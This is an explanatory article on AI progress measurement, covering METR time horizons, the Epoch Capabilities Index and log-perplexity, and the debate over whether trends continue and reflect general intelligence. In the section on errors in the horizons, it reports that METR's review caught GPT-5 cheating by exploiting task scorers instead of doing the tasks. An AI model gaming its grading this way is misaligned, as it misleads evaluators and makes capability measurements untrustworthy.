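# Will AI progress trends continue, and do benchmark gains show general intelligence?

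## What is being disputed?

The scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on standard tests have risen for years, at a fairly steady rate on several measures. Forecasters often extend this trend, and many of them use it to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people can. This method works only if the trend continues and the tests measure general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at the particular tasks tested.

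Either claim could be true without the other. Scores on coding problems could climb for another twenty years without AI systems getting any better at running a company. Or a test could measure general ability well, and scores on it could still level off because developers ran short of money or chips.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) draws the same distinction between whether the current trajectory will continue and whether it leads to general intelligence. It then merges the two questions into one disagreement between a "continuation and sufficiency" camp and a "plateau and insufficiency" camp. This leaves no camp for the two mixed answers, continuation with insufficiency and plateau with sufficiency, although both have serious arguments behind them.

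### The four positions

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, answers yes to both questions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, he proposes basing a shared benchmark of general intelligence on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he expects new "transformative capabilities" as that measure improves further. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, holds a similar view. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years.

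One can also expect benchmark scores to keep rising and still doubt that they show general intelligence. Rob Wiblin sets out an argument for this view in a July 2026 podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. The argument is that developers can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so models become superb at clean, well-specified tasks but may stay mediocre at messy ones, like managing a shop. Wiblin calls this the strongest case against AI today, though his own forecast for AGI moved about a year closer over the same months. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence for a more basic reason. He argues that systems that work by predicting the next piece of text have no model of the world and cannot plan, and so cannot reach human level.

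The reverse combination, in which benchmark scores do reflect general ability but stop rising so fast, gets less attention. Wiblin argues that part of the recent growth in computing power for AI has come from diverting chips and memory away from phones, games and other computers, and that by 2030 the AI industry will be on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory produced, leaving much less to divert. Progress could then slow even if today's models have real general ability.

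Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, answers no to both questions. Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of their range because he doubts both the current designs and how far deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) can go. His 2022 essay was titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

These four positions are simplified, and many people fall between them or assign a probability to each. People also disagree about a separate question, how quickly very capable AI would change the economy. Someone can expect AGI soon and still think that regulation, habit and slow-moving organisations will hold back its effects for decades.

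### How developers make a model

The dispute is mostly about large language models, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages, and the two sides often disagree about which stage is responsible for gains in performance.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and computer code and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To measure the result, developers compute the model's average error in predicting the next token on text they kept out of the training data. This average is called the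 log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pachocki wants the industry to share this measure.

The next step is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. As Wiblin describes it, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program automatically checks which ones succeeded or made progress, and training reinforces what the model did in those attempts. This suits mathematics and coding, where a proof checker or software tests can check answers quickly and with few resources. Business strategy is poorly suited to this method because the effects of a decision may take months to appear, and even then nobody may be able to tell whether it was right.

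The last ingredient is extra computation when the model answers a question. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before giving its answer. Wiblin estimates that these chains have become hundreds or thousands of times longer over several years, mainly because people now give models much bigger tasks. The developer pays for training once per model, but this extra computation adds a cost to every question.

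Pachocki's view is that pretraining creates the ability and later techniques draw it out. Not everyone would describe it that way, and the difference matters for measurement. A score on a coding test mixes the effects of all the stages, while log-perplexity misses much of the improvement in capabilities. The OpenAI post itself acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering the model's perplexity at all.

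### Benchmarks and straight lines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One of the best known is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly in 2020. By 2024, several frontier models (those at or near the best performance at the time) scored above 86 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts.

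At that point the benchmark is saturated, meaning the leading models all score about the same and it barely helps to rank them. Scores flatten near the top because the test has no harder questions left, so the flattening isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving. Researchers have therefore looked for measures without a fixed top score. The two discussed most often are the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

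Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line is easy to misread as slow and steady growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It would reach 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. On an ordinary chart, this curve stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Since each doubling also takes the same time, the line is straight.

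In symbols, if the starting length is L₀ and the doubling time is T, the length after time t is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/T.

The right-hand formula describes a straight line with slope 1/T. A shorter doubling time means a steeper line.

Small differences in slope produce large differences in the forecast. A system that starts at one hour reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 after two if the doubling time is four months, but only about 3.3 and 11 hours if it is seven months. For the trend to continue, each new doubling also has to add as much as all the previous progress combined.

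### How the argument got here

The dispute predates today's AI models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve themselves very quickly. The exchange is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to take somewhere between a few hours and a few years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the gradual view. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so slightly worse AI will arrive first and will have transformed the world before the better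 version exists. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano made this view testable. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Since the economy currently takes about 25 years to double, even his "slow takeoff" would be faster than any growth in history.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated each other in late 2021. Yudkowsky objected that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, and still be a shock on the measures that people care about. He also cited the jump in abilities from apes to humans. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, so that the same growth rate produces a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and completely changes society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Much of that debate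 relied on historical comparisons, with nuclear weapons and Bitcoin on one side and chess engines and ships on the other. Since 2025 people have argued much more about measured trend lines. When OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models in November 2026, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reported that the figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions, including the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement and Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Yudkowsky's complaint would stand even if the graph were perfectly accurate.

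### What hangs on the answer

Forecasts based on the same charts differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. Those who think current methods are enough, with incremental improvements, expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs some targeted new designs expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who see fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Forecasts depend as much on the choice of target as on the rate of progress. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The two targets sound nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. Two forecasters can therefore agree about a trend line and still disagree about what it has to reach.

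Governments worry first about how much time they have to prepare. Astral Codex Ten points out that gradual, visible progress would leave time to test weaker systems and bring institutions on board, while sudden progress would require safeguards to be ready beforehand. Rules and spending that assume very short timelines could prove premature. But governments that wait for the evidence to settle could lose all the time they had to prepare, which Sarma and colleagues think is a real danger on the shortest timelines.

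An AI system can fall well short of general intelligence and still be dangerous in a single field such as cyberattack or biology, so governments have reason to watch benchmarks even if the scores overstate the breadth of a system's abilities. What the scores measure matters even more if someone wants to regulate by them. In the OpenAI post, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor what their models do. If those measurements track the abilities people fear only loosely, developers could stop at a harmless point or pass a dangerous one while still within the limits.

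## How is AI progress measured, and what do the measures show?

Ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, for example, a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating, because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Frontier models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. Harder benchmarks have replaced the old ones, but nobody knows how 45 percent on a new benchmark compares with 90 percent on an old one. A chart of any single benchmark therefore covers only a few years of models.

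The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meant to put weak old models and strong new ones on the same scale. The time horizon uses hours of human work as its scale. The ECI derives its scale from the pattern of benchmark scores, so it can use far more data, but its units are hard to interpret.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

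"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). A medium one is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). A long one is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor (eight hours). A program scores all the answers.

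The researchers then timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The researchers had no usable human times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated them.

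Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and where a task had a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly human performance. The time the model took didn't affect the result, so a model with a four-hour horizon might work for only ten minutes.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the last step is to fit a curve to that decline. For each model, the probability of success on a task is

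p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted to the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50 percent horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the model succeeds with probability σ(−0.6), about 35 percent. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the probability is σ(1.2), about 77 percent. At the 80 percent horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about five, so the 80 percent horizon is about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives a 95 percent horizon of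 eight minutes.

So this could correctly be called a four-hour, a 48-minute or an eight-minute model. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, but they had too few tasks to measure 95 percent horizons with any confidence. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 on its original task suite, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The shorter figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

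### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table shows METR's 50 percent horizons for some well-known models. The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the next five are Lee's rounded values. The last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which reports METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
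|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The newest model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, clearly above the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues took this as a hint that progress had sped up in 2024.

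Later results strengthened that hint. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the same chart. Over a year, the first rate means about seventeenfold growth and the second means eightfold. A doubling time of 3.6 months, between the two, means tenfold growth a year, while the original 207 days means only about 3.4-fold.

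Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that AI was progressing faster than she had expected. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, already somewhat above the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, half her forecast with ten months to go. She rightly doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

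By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The fitting procedure can locate the 50 percent point only if the suite includes both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. The longest tasks in the suite take people around 30 hours, but there are few of them, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Because it failed so few long tasks, a horizon of 60 hours fits the data almost as well as one of 10 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," and the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

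Statistical methods also started to matter more. In March, METR (2026) described an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. This probably explains why Becker gave a figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 while other accounts give 12. The 89-day doubling time also predates the fix.

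The obvious remedy is longer tasks, as METR (2026) said in its February progress report, which described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. But people have to do those tasks to establish how long they take. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many good programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

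METR ended the old chart with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and published an update with a new task suite on 20 November. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models are worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Growth therefore continued beyond the range of the old suite, which was uncertain while Mythos was near the limit of what that suite could measure. Timing people on such long tasks is still expensive, however, and a horizon of many days will probably depend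 more on estimated human times than a horizon of 40 minutes did.

### How far off could the horizons be?

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's time horizon, because if their tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor and the doubling time will hardly change. This reasoning applies less well to the apparent jump in early 2026, because the shortage of hard tasks affected only the newest models. Lee concludes that the acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

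A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) falls in the flat stretch, so it was probably a smaller improvement than it appears on the chart. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is outside that stretch, so the same correction doesn't apply. Nguyen and Fithian don't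 dispute the exponential growth, and they note that the method doesn't build in the trend, because it doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons.

They also report that 29 percent of the 228 tasks have no valid measured human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and that METR relies on an expert's figure for those. Cotra says that the times for long tasks are more often guessed. The human data are therefore weakest for the long tasks used to measure the newest models.

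A model's time horizon depends on which people are timed on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon is therefore best understood as an hour of work for a skilled newcomer, which might take someone who knows the project 3 to 12 minutes.

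Cheating can also push the numbers up. A program scores each attempt, and a model can sometimes pass by exploiting that program without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. In the invented example above, suppose that one in five apparent successes on four-hour tasks were cheats, so the true success rate was 40 percent instead of 50. If the slope stays the same, the horizon drops from 240 minutes to about 150. With a doubling time of four months, that is less than three months of progress. Cheating would distort the trend only if newer models cheated more or less than older ones.

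The harshest criticism of the human data is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His main target is HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks and nearly all of those lasting between one minute and several hours. METR recruited the 140 people who attempted HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional network, and Witkin calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from so few people to all software engineers. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Around a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

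Witkin is right that three people are too few to reliably estimate how long any one task takes humans. But the curve combines all the tasks, so random errors partly cancel out, and a bias that affects most tasks in the same direction matters more. His two main complaints may well bias the horizons in opposite directions. If METR's contacts are faster than typical programmers, the human times are too short and the horizons understate what models can do compared with an ordinary engineer. Hourly pay would have the opposite effect if it slowed people down.

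The effect of pay is also less clear than it looks, because METR offered bonuses for speed, as Witkin himself reports. The fastest person to complete a task successfully received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone had spent on it. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus was $300, four times what someone would earn by working an extra hour. But only one person could win it, so someone who had fallen behind had little reason to hurry.

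*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the chart's authors has explained why he thinks the central findings survive criticism of the method. The 2025 paper also partly answers Witkin. It argues that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still reach tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so it would delay each milestone by just under two years at the original rate, or by 13 months if the doubling time is four months.

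This answer fails if the bias grows with the length of the task, for example because people dawdle more on long jobs. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If the times for short tasks were right but those for 12-hour tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true number of doublings would be six and a half and the doubling time 5.4 months, which is noticeably slower but still fast. Witkin's criticism seriously weakens claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of a software engineer's work", but has much less effect on the claim that models improved rapidly on METR's tasks. The objection about public solutions is harder to dismiss, since newer models might have memorised more of them.

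### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took a different approach with the ECI, which needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the statistics behind it. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the test-takers, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The formula is

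score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The slope α_b depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise sharply once models reach that level, while a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a slower rise. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

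This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose all slopes are 1. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we set at 0. A middle model scores 88 percent on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 2, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. It scores only 12 percent on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4, since σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. A new model scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common. The real calculation uses many such links at once, and Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide too few links.

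The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI rescales and shifts these numbers to make them easier to read. A model with 150 points isn't 20 percent more capable than one with 125, and neither number is related to human IQ.

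Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves, but they are still hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them to jumps between familiar models. On their scale, o1-mini is better than GPT-4 by about half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. If he is right, a straight line on an ECI chart can't show that capability is growing steadily, because a five-point gain near the bottom may not be the same amount of improvement as one near the top.

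A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's tables in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The 17-point gain in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that estimate.

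### Do the two measures agree?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points. At 15 points a year, that is three doublings a year, or one every four months, which matches the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's chart. The essay's main argument, however, is that ECI and the time horizon both exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

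Ho and colleagues had already found a similar link on their own scale. They fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon on about 60 percent of the models that had both figures, and then tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62 percent. Capability at the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units a year, which the formula turns into 7.6-fold growth in the horizon and a doubling time of about four months. (The main text of the paper rounds this to five months, but the working in its footnote gives four.)

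The ECI uses no human completion times, so its agreement with the METR trend makes it unlikely that the trend is just a result of errors in timing humans. But the two measures are not independent checks on general ability, because both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics and noted that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

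People also use the link to estimate horizons that METR's old suite couldn't measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the conversion rate holds for models beyond those used to calculate it. If the horizon doubled every six points instead of every five, a gain of 15 points a year would double it every 4.8 months, and the projected horizon after three years would be little more than a third as long.

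## Can past data tell a lasting trend from one that will flatten?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same measurements. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended METR's exponential trend and predicted that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a slightly longer run of METR's data and found that the curve had passed its steepest point in June 2025. Both curves fit the measured points fairly well and differ mainly in their predictions for later years.

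### Why the two curves look the same at first

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Call the ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that matches the curve early on. The logistic value L is then

L = E / (1 + E/K), and so L/E = 1 − L/K.

The right-hand formula means that a logistic curve lies 10 percent below the matching exponential when it reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, and 50 percent below when it reaches 50 percent.

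Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve that doubles every four months at first and has a hidden ceiling of 160 hours. When the horizon reaches 16 hours, an exponential with the same early growth is at 17.8 hours. About 13 months later, after log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 doublings, the exponential has grown ninefold to 160 hours, while the logistic curve is at 80 hours, half its ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Months since 10 percent | Shortfall against the exponential | Current doubling time |
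|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | 10 percent | 4.4 months |
| 25 percent | 6 | 25 percent | 5.3 months |
| 50 percent | 13 | 50 percent | 8 months |
| 75 percent | 19 | 75 percent | 16 months |
| 90 percent | 25 | 90 percent | 40 months |

METR's measurements are far too noisy to show the gap in the first row. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, so wide that even the twofold gap at half the ceiling could go undetected.

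Pooling many models gives a better estimate of the trend's slope than of any single point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in human completion times. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14 percent, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This supports the estimate of how fast the horizon has grown, but it doesn't help much in detecting a ceiling, because a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling has a doubling time only 11 percent longer than at the start.

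ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be ruled out using the public data. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. METR would then understate the longest horizons, and a steady exponential would appear to flatten.

Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that fitting a logistic curve using data from only its left side can produce "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data. Suppose the exponential trend puts the next model at 16 hours. A measurement 1 percent lower, about 15.8 hours, would imply a ceiling of nearly 1,600 hours. A measurement of 15.2 hours would imply about 300 hours, and one of 12.8 hours would imply 64. A measurement above 16 hours would imply no ceiling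 at all. METR calls the logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown, but a logistic curve with a high ceiling fits as well as an exponential, and the data can't show how high the ceiling is.

### Scores, horizons and ability can level off separately

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, so it must level off even if capability keeps growing. If the slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index formula is 1 and capability rises by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. The annual gain peaks at 23 points and shrinks to 7, although capability grows at the same pace throughout.

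The time horizon has no maximum, but the measured horizon can stall when a test suite runs out of long tasks. It can also keep growing while a model's accuracy on each step levels off. Suppose a model has to get every step of a task right. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 percent it can manage 138 steps, and at 99.75 percent about 277. Accuracy rises by less each time as it nears 100 percent, but the length of task the model can finish doubles. Ge and colleagues credit this argument to a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues.

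A plateau in ability itself is harder to define. If Lewis is right that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, researchers could still tell if progress had stopped completely, because new models would no longer beat old ones. But whether progress was slowing down would depend on the units they chose.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes shows how the choice of units could mislead. A steadily improving model would pass through it quickly and then appear to slow down at around half an hour. Someone looking for a plateau could easily mistake that slowdown for the start of one.

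### A model that predicts a plateau

Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons for 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It was steepest on 6 June 2025, and the horizons since late 2024 lay along its nearly straight middle section. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-shaped curve, but its steepest point was far in the future.

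Ge and colleagues then built a model with two components. The base component covers pretraining and other training unrelated to reasoning. The second component is reasoning, the explicit training of models to work through long chains of thought, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. In simplified form,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Both components follow logistic curves over time, and the reasoning component is zero for models without reasoning training. The components multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model but greatly improves a strong one. In the fitted model, the base component passed its steepest point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to reach its steepest point on 6 June 2026. The overall forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens toward a plateau.

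To compare the fits, Ge and colleagues calculated the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. It was 27 for the single logistic curve, 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that this comparison isn't rigorous. They tested each curve on the data used to fit it. Their single logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters and their two-component model has six, while the exponential has two. Extra parameters let a curve follow the data more closely even if its forecast is wrong.

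The result also depends heavily on how error is measured. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic curve to the horizons themselves. With squared errors in minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total. Predicting one minute for GPT-2, whose true horizon was two seconds, adds less than 1, although the prediction is 30 times too high. The logistic curve therefore fits better mostly because it matches the newest models, and six years of earlier growth barely affect the comparison.

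Ge and colleagues also tried the two-component model with exponential growth in both components, and the error rose to 2,875. This is not strong evidence against exponential growth, because that version becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to match METR's error of 340. The error is probably higher because they used a different method, fitting the version to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

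### How the plateau forecast has held up

The single logistic curve was out of date almost immediately. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and this one was steepest around June 2025. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, two models released around then, were between one and a half and two hours, according to tdo, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in the same month as the paper, was about 14.5 hours. The March correction lowered it to about 12, but even the bottom of the corrected interval, about 5 hours, is above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had said they were using the curve to locate the steepest point, not to forecast accurately.

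The two-component model can't be dismissed so quickly, because it was supposed to follow METR's original trend until July 2026. That trend rises from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about seven hours by early July. METR's central estimates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had passed that level months earlier, so the two-component model and the original trend were both too low.

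Growth hasn't stalled since July either. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubles from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. OpenAI's employees may have changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so the two rates may not be comparable.

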